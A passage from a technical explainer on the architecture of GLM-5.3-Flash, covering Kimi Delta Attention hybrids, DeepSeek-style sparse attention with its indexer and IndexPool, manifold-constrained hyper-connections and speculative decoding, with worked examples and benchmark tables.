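In Moonshot's main experiment, which was unusually well controlled, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two had three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, using Gated DeltaNet in one model and KDA in the other.

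| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from long text) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (telling apart similar passages in long text) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench V2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
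| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid did best on most of the long-text tests, which used contexts of 128,000 tokens. The abstract's claim of a sizeable lead over full attention "across all evaluated tasks" is overstated, because full attention was ahead on LongBench V2 and two other long-text scores. After instruction training, full attention also led on EvalPlus, by 62.6 to 61.0. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid fell behind full attention on long texts while the KDA hybrid did not, which suggests that the separate forgetting rates matter most on long texts.

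To choose the ratio, the researchers trained smaller models with 16 layers and compared their perplexity (lower is better) on text kept out of training.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Using three KDA layers per full-attention layer instead of one makes a negligible difference to quality, so the reason to choose 3-to-1 is that it needs half as many full-attention layers. Removing the short convolution from the 3-to-1 model raised its perplexity to 5.70, as much as increasing the ratio to 7-to-1 did.

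The researchers also trained models of five sizes, with 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters, and estimated that full attention needs 1.16 times as much computation to reach the same quality. They trained the KDA models with settings tuned for full attention, so the comparison if anything favours full attention.

The KDA hybrid's speed advantage over the full-attention model grows with context length. The two processed prompts of up to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed, but the hybrid was 2.9 times as fast at a million tokens. When decoding a single request at that length, it was 2.2 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of about six times comes from using the memory freed by the smaller KV cache to serve more requests at once.

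This is good evidence that KDA can replace most full-attention layers. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3-Flash as a whole, which has six times as many active parameters and pairs KDA with sparse attention. Zhang and colleagues mention that pairing only as an idea for future work.

### What a fixed-size state cannot do

The 2 × 2 example also shows the method's limit. After the second step, the state holds `x` and `y` under two keys at right angles, and in two dimensions no third key can be at right angles to both. Suppose the program now sets `z`, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (8, 4), at full writing strength and with no decay. The layer finds (3, 4) under that key, although `z` has not been stored yet, and writes the difference, (5, 0). The rows become (8, 0) and (4, 5). A query for `z` correctly returns (8, 4), but a query for `x` now returns (8, 0) instead of (5, 0).

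A head with 128 dimensions can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another. Keys that are nearly at right angles interfere only slightly, and the model can spread information over 2,176 KDA heads. But a million tokens of source code or contracts can contain far more names, numbers and clauses than the heads' states can store exactly. Each layer also has to select what to keep before the model has processed any later question about the text.

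Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, measured this weakness, independently of Moonshot and Z.ai. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with KDA alone and one with a full-attention layer after every three KDA layers. On nine common-sense tests with short inputs the two were level, at 54.1 and 53.9. On tests that ask for a fact from a given text, they were not:

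| Source of the fact | KDA alone | KDA with full attention, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages (SQuAD) | 38.2 | 42.7 |
| Web pages (SWDE) | 49.6 | 64.8 |
| Regulatory documents (FDA) | 30.4 | 64.8 |

The occasional attention layer adds little to general ability at this scale but can double the accuracy of exact recall, so designers rarely use linear attention alone in large models. They usually combine it with full attention. Some developers instead use sliding-window attention, which keeps memory use constant by attending only to the most recent tokens. Unlike Z.ai's sparse attention, it cannot look up a distant detail.

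The linear-attention layers probably also help the model find distant text, although Z.ai's documentation describes linear attention as handling local dependencies and sparse attention as handling relevant global context. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of hybrids that combine linear and softmax attention, found that the linear layers help build the query that the other layers use to search the text. If GLM-5.3-Flash works the same way, a failure to find a distant detail could begin in a KDA layer, even though a sparse layer does the lookup.

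Standard KDA can shrink or overwrite what its state holds, but it also cannot swap two stored items in a single update. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models to follow shuffled objects, as in a shell game, on sequences of up to 32 moves. On longer sequences, standard KDA failed, but a version that allows forgetting rates down to −1 and writing strengths up to 2 kept working, at 96–97% of standard KDA's speed. In the 1.3-billion-parameter language models, this extension made almost no difference to the common-sense average, and in the hybrid it lowered the score on the regulatory documents from 64.8 to 58.9.

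*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, 2026) addresses another restriction in KDA, which uses a single number, β, to set both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 controls the two separately. It averaged 53.1 on the same common-sense tests, against 52.3 for KDA, and gained most when the model had to find several items in a long text. But Siems and colleagues followed the same training recipe and got 54.1 from KDA with a newer formula for the forgetting rates. Such a detail can evidently matter as much as the choice between the two methods, so it is too early to call KDA outdated.

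### When software leaves the KDA layers out

GLM-5.3-Flash shares much of its structure with GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 has no linear attention. vcruz305 warns that reusing the GLM-5.2 code to convert GLM-5.3-Flash to another format, with only the model's name changed in the configuration, drops the 34 KDA layers, because that code covers only the 11 sparse-attention layers. The converted model then has no attention in three quarters of its layers. It also loses its main source of information about word order, because the remaining attention layers have no position encoding. vcruz305 had to register GLM-5.3-Flash as a new architecture and add the convolutions and gates to the list of known weights.

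An error message is the better outcome. One Hugging Face user posted an error from a version of vLLM that doesn't support the model. The message listed the forgetting-rate weights of the first layer, and another user pointed to the special vLLM release for GLM-5.3-Flash. A file converted with vcruz305's method can also be checked directly. The setting `head_count_kv` is 0 for a KDA layer and 1 for a sparse one, so the 45 main layers should show 34 zeros and 11 ones.

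## How the sparse-attention layers find earlier text

A KDA layer's fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text, so the 11 sparse-attention layers look up earlier tokens directly. Each works in five steps.

1. It compresses the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 512 and stores the result in the KV cache.
2. The indexer, a small network inside the layer, computes a separate vector of 128 numbers for the token and merges these vectors in groups of four.
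3. The indexer compares the current token with every earlier group and gives each group a score.
4. The layer selects the highest-scoring groups, up to a total of 2,048 tokens.
5. Full attention runs over the stored vectors of those tokens and ignores the rest of the text.

Steps 1 and 5 are multi-head latent attention (MLA). The scoring and selection come from DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. MLA and DSA work together in the same 11 layers, although SGLang's guide lists MLA, DSA and KDA side by side, which can suggest three kinds of layer.

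### One short vector for each token

A sparse layer has 64 heads, with keys and values of 256 numbers each. Ordinary attention would store all of them, or 32,768 numbers per token. MLA stores a single vector *c* of 512 numbers, from which each head *i* can compute its own key and value:

*c*ₛ = *W*ᶜ*h*ₛ

*k*ₛ,ᵢ = *W*ᴷᵢ*c*ₛ and *v*ₛ,ᵢ = *W*ⱽᵢ*c*ₛ

Here *h*ₛ is the vector of token *s* as it enters the layer, and the *W*s are learned matrices. Rebuilding 64 keys and values for every stored token would waste much of the gain, but the software can avoid it by changing the order of the multiplications:

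*q* · (*W*ᴷ*c*) = (*W*ᴷᵀ*q*) · *c*

The model multiplies the query by the key matrix once, which turns 256 numbers into 512, and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. For the values, it adds up the weighted *c* vectors and then applies the value matrix once to the sum.

All 64 heads therefore read the same stored vectors. This suits sparse attention, because the hardware can fetch each selected vector once and use it 64 times. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives this sharing as the reason for building DSA on this form of MLA. The sharing also means that all the heads in a layer must use the same 2,048 tokens, whereas in full attention each head can concentrate on different parts of the text.

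### How the indexer scores earlier text

The indexer has 32 heads of its own. For the current token *t*, each head *j* has a query *q*ₜ,ⱼ of 128 numbers and a weight *w*ₜ,ⱼ. Each earlier token *s* has only one key, *k*ₛ, which all the heads share. *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the score as

*I*ₜ,ₛ = Σⱼ *w*ₜ,ⱼ · ReLU(*q*ₜ,ⱼ · *k*ₛ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the invented example below, the indexer has two heads, one with the query (1, 0) and the weight 0.5, and the other with the query (0, 1) and the weight 2. The layer is allowed to read two of the four tokens.

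| Earlier token | Key | Head 1 after ReLU | Head 2 after ReLU | Score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | yes |
| B | (−6, 3) | 0 | 3 | 6.0 | yes |
| C | (2, −2) | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | no |
| D | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | no |

Token B ranks first even though it matches head 1 very badly. Without ReLU, that mismatch would lower B's score to 3, behind A. ReLU therefore lets a token get a high score by being relevant in one respect. However, DeepSeek says it chose ReLU for its speed.

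The layer uses the score only to select tokens. Attention then computes new weights for them from the 512-number vectors, so a token that barely made the selection can still receive the largest weight.

The indexer needs 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications to score one entry, while full attention needs 65,536 for each token it reads. The indexer can also work in the compact FP8 format.

### How an indexer learns what to select

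Selection is a yes-or-no choice, so a slight change in a score usually leaves the selected set unchanged. The error in predicting the next token therefore gives the indexer no useful signal, so DeepSeek trains it to imitate full attention instead.

For each token, the training software adds up the attention weights that all the heads give to each earlier token, and scales the sums so that they total 1. This is the target *p*. Softmax turns the indexer's scores into a second distribution, and training reduces the distance between the two, which DeepSeek measures as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

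*L* = Σₜ Σₛ *p*ₜ,ₛ · log(*p*ₜ,ₛ / Softmax(*I*ₜ)ₛ)

Suppose full attention divides its weight over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An indexer that rates them all equally has a loss of about 0.30. If its ratings change to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.03.

DeepSeek started from a finished model with full attention and trained in two stages.

| | Warm-up | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|
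| Parameters that change | Indexer only | All |
| Attention reads | Every earlier token | 2,048 selected tokens |
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Training text | 2.1 billion tokens | 943.7 billion tokens |

During the long stage, the indexer still learns only to match attention, and the other parameters learn only to predict text. The indexer's loss now covers just the selected tokens, because the model no longer computes attention for the others. If the indexer wrongly leaves out a token, this loss does not directly correct it, which makes the short warm-up with full attention important.

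Z.ai's documentation does not describe how the company trained the indexer in GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai could not have used DeepSeek's recipe unchanged, because this indexer scores groups of tokens and would need a training target for each group.

### What IndexPool changes

Attention over 2,048 tokens costs the same at any context length, but the indexer still has to scan the whole text for every new token. *IndexCache* (2026), a paper on reducing this cost, points out that the total work of scanning a prompt therefore still grows with the square of its length. Z.ai's remedy is IndexPool, which combines the indexer's keys for four neighbouring tokens into one:

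*k̄* = *a*₁*k*₁ + *a*₂*k*₂ + *a*₃*k*₃ + *a*₄*k*₄

The documentation says only that the pooling is weighted. Weighting matters because a plain average can hide a relevant token among irrelevant neighbours. Suppose the four tokens in one group match a query with strengths of 8, −2, −2 and −2, while all four in another group match it with a strength of 2. Their plain averages are 0.5 and 2, so the second group would rank higher. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first group's pooled strength is 5, which ranks it above the second.

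The names of two parameter blocks that vcruz305 lists for IndexPool hint at how the model sets the weights. One contains "gate", which suggests that the weights depend on the tokens' content. The other contains "ape", probably short for "absolute position embedding", which would be a learned adjustment for a token's place within its group. In either case, the indexer has to fix the weights when it stores the pooled key, before it processes any later question. A token that seems unimportant at that point contributes little to the key and is harder to find later.

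The table shows the computation in one sparse layer for one new token. It counts multiplications and additions separately and excludes sorting the scores.

| Tokens in context | Pooled entries to score | Share of tokens read | Indexer (million operations) | Attention over the selection (million) | Full attention for comparison (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 512 | 100% | 4 | 268 | 268 |
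| 8,192 | 2,048 | 25% | 17 | 268 | 1,074 |
| 131,072 | 32,768 | 1.6% | 268 | 268 | 17,180 |
| 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 0.2% | 2,147 | 268 | 137,439 |

Up to 2,048 tokens, the layer attends to every token, so selection makes no difference. At about 131,000 tokens, the indexer does as much arithmetic as the attention it selects tokens for, and at the full context window it does eight times as much. Even at that length, the two together need about 57 times fewer operations than full attention.

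At full context, the search for relevant text takes about 27 billion operations per token across all 11 sparse layers, somewhat less than the 33 billion that the active parameters require. Without IndexPool, it would take about 97 billion, far more than the rest of the model's arithmetic.

Measurements on related models confirm that the search becomes the slowest part. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) timed how long eight Nvidia B200 processors took to process million-token prompts. On GLM-5.3, scoring and selection took 58% of the time, more than five times as long as the sparse attention. Choosing the highest scores, which the operation counts above omit, alone took nearly twice as long as the attention. The share was still 53% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which, like GLM-5.3-Flash, scores one entry for every four tokens, so merging four entries into one does not remove the bottleneck.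 GLM-5.3-Flash has another advantage, because three quarters of its layers have no indexer, but Park and Hwu did not time it.

Indexers take up a smaller share of the time when a model is writing its answer. Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, ran GLM-5 with an indexer in only one of every 32 layers and let the other layers reuse its selection. With a 195,000-token context and a single user, the model generated tokens 24% faster, so the indexers must have taken up about a fifth of the original time.

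### Whether 2,048 counts tokens or groups

The configuration file sets `index_topk` to 2,048 and `index_kpool` to 4. The way serving software handles the selection shows that `index_topk` counts tokens, so the layer selects 512 groups and reads all four tokens in each. If `index_topk` counted groups, the layer would read 8,192 tokens.

The 2,048 selected entries appear to be individual tokens rather than groups of tokens. After selection, the software passes attention a table of the stored vectors to read, each belonging to one token. According to FriendliAI, the table has 2,176 columns, enough for the 2,048 selected entries and an "always-selected tail", rounded up to a multiple of 128. Selecting 2,048 groups would require more than 8,192 columns.

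The tail evidently consists of the latest tokens that do not yet fill a group of four. These tokens have no pooled key, so the indexer cannot find them, and the layer always reads them. A similar problem arises in prefill because the software already has the whole prompt, so the pooled key of the current token's group could contain information from later tokens, which the model must not use. The tail has at most three tokens, so the list needs 2,051 entries, and the next multiple of 128 is 2,176.

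In *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*, posted on Nvidia's forum, a developer reports that tail entries never duplicate the main selection. This fits the reading above, since one would expect no duplicates if the tail entries come from an unfinished group. The developer's attention software accepted only 2,048 entries, so the developer shortened the list but kept the tail. FriendliAI instead compiled a version of the software for 2,176 entries. Shortening the list drops at most a few selected tokens, which should rarely matter.

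### How the layers work without position encoding

Most language models mark word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the attention score between them depends on their distance. The sparse layers of GLM-5.3-Flash omit this encoding (NoPE). The vLLM and SGLang projects both name NoPE as a feature their software has to support.

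Attention without position encoding treats the earlier text as an unordered collection. If it worked directly on the words' starting vectors, a question would get the same result after "Anna paid Ben" as after "Ben paid Anna", because both sentences would produce the same keys and values.

In GLM-5.3-Flash, text passes through three KDA layers before it reaches the first sparse layer. The KDA layers supply most of the information about word order. For example, after these layers, the vector for "Ben" in "Anna paid Ben" carries information about the payment, but in "Ben paid Anna" it does not, because "Ben" comes first. The sparse layer therefore stores different vectors for the two sentences, which lets it distinguish the payer from the recipient. The sparse layers themselves add information about order only by ensuring that a token cannot attend to later ones.

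Z.ai's documentation does not explain the choice of NoPE, but the design has advantages. With RoPE, the software could not merge the key matrix into the query as described above, because a rotation that depends on position would come between them. DeepSeek's models work around this by storing 64 extra numbers for each token to encode its position, which NoPE makes unnecessary. NoPE also avoids the rotation angles that RoPE would produce in very long texts and that were rare in training. The Kimi Linear experiments showed that a model can use NoPE without losing quality.

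Software written for DeepSeek's models still expects the 64 positional numbers. FriendliAI and the developer on Nvidia's forum both use zeros in their place. Rotating zeros leaves them unchanged, and they add nothing to any attention score, so the model's results stay the same.

### Whether the combination is a first

Z.ai's documentation calls GLM-5.3-Flash the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. The model card says only that the combination is new to the GLM series.

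The obvious rivals for the title each lack one half of the combination.

| Model | Linear attention | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 | KDA | Full attention |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | Sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA | Sparse attention |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same kind of attention in every layer and uses MLA to store tokens. Raschka describes it as a mixture of sparse and full attention, but Dilbaz and colleagues state that every layer has an indexer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which came out before GLM-5.3-Flash, makes attention more efficient by both compressing the stored tokens and selecting from them.

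Z.ai's claim therefore holds against the best-known open models. But it depends on the word "frontier", which has no agreed definition and excludes smaller research models that may have combined the two methods earlier. The idea was already in the Kimi Linear paper, so Z.ai's contribution was to implement it in a large open model.

### What selection can miss

If the indexer gives the decisive passage a low score, a sparse layer can skip it, even if the attention heads would have given it a high weight under full attention. Z.ai says the hybrid design preserves precise long-context capabilities, but its documentation gives no retrieval score for GLM-5.3-Flash. The footnotes of the model card describe nine benchmarks, none of which tests finding facts in a long text. Two of them, NL2Repo and DeepSWE, allow contexts of 1 million and 400,000 tokens, but they measure programming and do not show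 how much of that text the model had to retrieve.

The developer on Nvidia's forum ran a retrieval test on a copy of the model with four-bit experts. The model exactly reproduced a fact placed 8,443 tokens deep. This shows that the installation worked, but it hardly tests the indexer, because a sparse layer reads about a quarter of a text of that length. The developer then ran the same kind of test with a limit of 262,144 tokens, using a unique code in the middle of a document, and called that length "runtime-proven". Even at that length, a unique code is easy to find because nothing else in the document resembles it.

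DeepSeek provides the most direct comparison between selection and full attention. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental release with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3.2, differs in design from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus only in its sparse attention. It scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, a test made up of questions about long stories. Sparse attention evidently did no serious harm on these tests. But V3.2-Exp also had extra training on almost 950 billion tokens, which may have raised its scores and hidden a small loss from selection. DeepSeek trained both models for contexts of 128,000 tokens. At that length, a sparse-attention layer reads 1.6% of the text, eight times the share that GLM-5.3-Flash reads at its limit.

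Park and Hwu compared GLM-5.3's normal indexer, which scores every token, with two faster methods that score only about 24,000 candidates. One, HiSA, divides the text into blocks of adjacent tokens, averages the indexer's keys in each block and searches only the blocks that score best. The other, their own AttentionIndex, groups tokens with similar keys, wherever they are in the text.

| Test of GLM-5.3 | Every token scored | HiSA | AttentionIndex |
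|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (synthetic retrieval, 128,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 81.8 | 62.6 | 77.5 |
| InfiniteBench (eight kinds of long-text task) | 83.0 | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| LongBench-v2 (reasoning over long documents) | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

The RULER and InfiniteBench scores come from about 200 questions each, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but the 19-point loss on RULER is far too large to be. Missing tokens lowers accuracy most when the answer depends on particular details, and much less when the question requires reasoning about the whole document. A model can therefore do well on LongBench-v2 even if its indexer misses many of the tokens it should find.

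Park and Hwu had no full-attention version of GLM-5.3 to compare with, so these results do not measure how much the model loses through its normal indexer. Its RULER score is 18 points short of perfect, which could be due to selection, other weaknesses of the model, or both.

HiSA's failure is relevant to IndexPool because both merge the keys of adjacent tokens. With about 8,000 candidates, HiSA found 84% of the tokens that the full search would have selected from a 16,000-token text, but only 42% from a 256,000-token text. A block's averaged key can score low even when a few of its tokens are highly relevant, and a longer text has more blocks to choose from while the number of candidates stays the same.

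IndexPool should be much less prone to this, since it merges only four tokens, weights them, and was part of the model during training, whereas HiSA was added to a finished model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also trained with one entry for every four tokens, and when it scored every entry, it reached 81.2 on InfiniteBench and 77.8 on RULER, not far below GLM-5.3. A model can evidently retrieve well with fourfold merging. Z.ai's documentation includes no test of GLM-5.3-Flash without merging, so how much it reduces retrieval accuracy there is unknown.

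The figure of 0.2% at full context applies to one layer and one new token, so it understates how much of the text the model can use. Each sparse layer makes its own selection, and these can differ considerably. In GLM-5, which has an indexer in every layer, Dilbaz and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.26 between neighbouring layers, as a share of all the tokens that either layer selected. Two neighbouring layers therefore have only about 850 of their 2,048 tokens in common. If the 11 sparse layers of GLM-5.3-Flash selected entirely different tokens, they would read about 22,500, or 2% of a full context, to produce a single token. Each new token starts a new search, so over a long answer the model can use many more parts of the text. Questions that require many scattered details at once remain the hardest case, because no layer can combine more than about 2,050 tokens at a time.

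## How the layers are connected and how the draft layer speeds up output

Each of GLM-5.3-Flash's 45 layers has an attention step and a feed-forward step, so the model changes a token's vector 90 times. The results of the early steps have to reach the late ones intact, and manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) carry them there. A draft layer follows the last of the 45 layers and speeds up decoding.

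### From one stream to four

In most language models, each step adds its result to the vector it received:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *F*(*x*ₗ)

This is a residual connection, where *F* is attention or the feed-forward network and *l* numbers the steps. Each step only adds to the vector, so the starting vector is still a term in the sum after 90 steps. In training, the error signal travels back along the same path at full strength, which makes it possible to train very deep networks.

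Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, give each token several vectors, called streams, instead of one. GLM-5.3-Flash has four streams of 4,096 numbers each. At every step, the model combines the four streams into a single vector, runs attention or the feed-forward network on it, mixes the streams with one another, and adds the result to each stream. In the notation of DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose model also has this design, the step is

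*X*ₗ₊₁ = *B*ₗ*X*ₗ + *C*ₗ*F*(*A*ₗ*X*ₗ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *X*ₗ | The four streams, one per row | 4 × 4,096 |
| *A*ₗ | Weights for combining the streams into one vector | 4 numbers |
| *B*ₗ | Matrix that mixes the streams | 4 × 4 |
| *C*ₗ | Weights for adding the result to each stream | 4 numbers |

The model can carry 16,384 numbers per token from step to step, although attention and the feed-forward networks still process only 4,096. The streams exist only while the model processes a token, so they do not enlarge the KV cache. FriendliAI confirms that hyper-connections surround both attention and the feed-forward network in every layer. If Z.ai follows DeepSeek's formulas, each step computes its 24 coefficients from all 16,384 numbers. This would require about 393,000 parameters per step and 35 million in total, or 0.01% of the model.

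In *mHC*, the DeepSeek paper that introduced the constrained version, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested which coefficients matter most. Learning only the mixing matrix *B* lowered the training loss (the error in predicting the next token) by 0.022, and learning *A* and *C* as well brought the reduction to 0.027. Most of the benefit therefore comes from exchanging information between streams, but this exchange can also make training unstable.

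### Why the mixing needs a limit

Suppose two streams both hold the value 1, and the rows of *B* are (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). Each row adds up to 1.1, so both streams grow to 1.1 in one step. The table shows the value after repeated mixing, leaving out whatever the layers add.

| Sum of each row of *B* | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 90 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5,313 |
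| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00008 |

Xie and colleagues observed this growth in a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections. Over the model's 60 steps, the combined mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times, which takes an average growth of only 14% per step. The model's loss jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 of its 50,000 training steps.

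In mHC, no entry of *B* may be negative, and every row and every column must add up to 1. The row condition makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot produce a value larger than the largest input value. The column condition keeps the sum of the streams constant. The product of two such matrices is another of the same kind, so both properties hold over any number of layers.

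A mixing matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns streams holding 3 and 1 into streams holding 2.4 and 1.6. Their average is still 2, but the difference between them falls from 2 to 0.8. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the average of the streams always behaves exactly as in an ordinary residual network, while mixing can never increase the differences. The constraint that keeps the network stable therefore also makes information stored in those differences fade, unless the model learns mixing matrices that leave the streams nearly separate.

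### Normalising a 2 × 2 matrix

The model computes the raw entries of *B* from the token's streams plus a learned constant, so the mixing can differ from token to token. To make the entries satisfy the constraint, it first applies the exponential function, which makes them all positive. It then uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum.

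As an example, raw rows of (1.386, 0) and (0, 0) become (4, 1) and (1, 1) after the exponential.

| Operation | Rows of the matrix | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 1) and (1, 1) | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| Divide columns | (0.800, 0.500) and (0.200, 0.500) | 1.300 and 0.700 | 1 and 1 |
| Divide rows | (0.615, 0.385) and (0.286, 0.714) | 1 and 1 | 0.901 and 1.099 |
| Divide columns | (0.683, 0.350) and (0.317, 0.650) | 1.033 and 0.967 | 1 and 1 |
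| Divide rows | (0.661, 0.339) and (0.328, 0.672) | 1 and 1 | 0.989 and 1.011 |
| After many rounds | (0.667, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.667) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The second round of normalisation cuts the error in the column sums from 0.099 to 0.011, a ninth of its previous value. The finished matrix shrinks the difference between the streams to a third, and a ninth is the square of a third. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* gives the general rule that, close to the final matrix, each round multiplies the error by the square of the factor by which that matrix shrinks the difference. A matrix that keeps the streams nearly separate is therefore slow to normalise. If it preserves 95% of the difference, about 13% of the error remains after 20 rounds, the number DeepSeek uses.

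Such small errors built up in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model, where the combined matrices amplified signals by up to about 1.6 instead of exactly 1, though this is harmless compared with 3,000. *mHC-lite* (2026) removes the error by building *B* as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Four streams have 24 permutation matrices, and any weighted average of them satisfies the constraint exactly.

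### What DeepSeek's experiments found

Xie and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using four streams as GLM-5.3-Flash does. The largest had 4.1 billion active parameters and was trained on 262 billion tokens. They trained three versions of it, one with ordinary residual connections, one with unconstrained hyper-connections (HC) and one with mHC.

| Test of the 27-billion-parameter model | Residual | HC | mHC |
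|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
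| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

mHC did better than residual connections on every test and lowered the final loss by 0.021. Unconstrained hyper-connections achieved most of the same gain in test scores despite their instability, so the constraint's main contribution is to make training reliable. The improvement in loss shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

The extra streams need little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. An ordinary residual connection reads two vectors and writes one at each step, while a straightforward program for four streams reads about 21 and writes 13. DeepSeek merged several operations and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, which limited the increase in training time to 6.7%. The paper does not compare mHC with a residual model trained 6.7% longer, but that much extra training seems unlikely to produce a gain of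 4.5 points.

These results make mHC a reasonable choice for GLM-5.3-Flash, but they do not show how much it contributes to this model. GLM-5.3-Flash has 12 times as many parameters as DeepSeek's largest test model and trained on more than 100 times as many tokens. Most of its layers also use linear attention, which DeepSeek's test models did not have. Z.ai says in its documentation that it adopted mHC to improve scaling efficiency, but it has published no test that isolates mHC's effect in this model.

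### How the draft layer works

Since memory speed usually limits decoding, the hardware can process several tokens in one pass for little extra time, but ordinarily the next tokens are not known yet. Speculative decoding gets around this by guessing them:

1. The draft layer takes the main model's last vector and the newest token, and guesses the token after it.
2. It repeats this with its own output to guess further tokens, usually three to seven in all.
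3. The main model processes all the guesses in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
4. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that the main model rejects, and puts the main model's own choice in that place.

Suppose the text so far is "Thank you for your" and the guesses are "help", "with" and "this". If the main model accepts the first two but replaces "this" with "the", the pass yields three tokens, "help with the". If it rejects the first guess, the pass still yields one token. If it accepts all three, it also produces a fourth token from its probabilities after the last guess.

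When the software always picks the most likely token, it accepts a guess only if the main model ranks it first. With random sampling, it can always accept a guess when *p*, the main model's probability for the token, is at least *q*, the draft layer's probability, and otherwise accept it with probability *p*/*q*. For example, it accepts a guess with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8 three times out of four. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft layer gave a lower probability than the main model did. The final text then follows the main model's probabilities, as it would without drafting.

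Rounding can still change individual answers. *GLM-5.3-Flash + DFlash2 on SGLang*, a forum post about a separate draft network for the model, compared 20 answers generated with and without drafting at temperature 0, where they should match. Only one was identical, although the author saw no loss of quality.

Rejected draft tokens are harder to remove from a KDA layer than from a KV cache. The cache can drop their entries, but the KDA state has already blended them into its summary, so the software has to keep earlier copies of the state or recompute it. HelixML's *GLM-5.3-Flash on RTX PRO 6000, Part 1* (2026) reports that the number of KDA states that fit in memory fell from 543 to 234 when drafting was turned on.

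### How Z.ai trained earlier draft layers

A layer trained to guess one token ahead guesses less accurately when it has to build on its own guesses. Training a separate layer for each position would solve this but take more memory. For GLM-5, Z.ai trained three draft layers that shared the same parameters, so the finished model needs to store only one. *GLM-5* reports that with four guesses per pass on Z.ai's private prompts, this layer yielded an average of 2.76 tokens per pass (the acceptance length), against 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an Nvidia model that shares parameters in the same way, found that later guesses still fail more often, but that accuracy drops less than with separately trained layers.

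Z.ai improved the draft layer again for GLM-5.2. Its acceptance length rose from 4.56 to 5.10 when later guesses reused the first guess's token selection and cached data. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, reports that rejection sampling then raised it to 5.29 and a new training objective raised it to 5.47. These numbers are not comparable with GLM-5's 2.76, which was measured with four guesses and so could not exceed five tokens per pass. Z.ai's documentation gives no acceptance length for GLM-5.3-Flash and does not say which of these methods it uses.

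### Working out the speed-up

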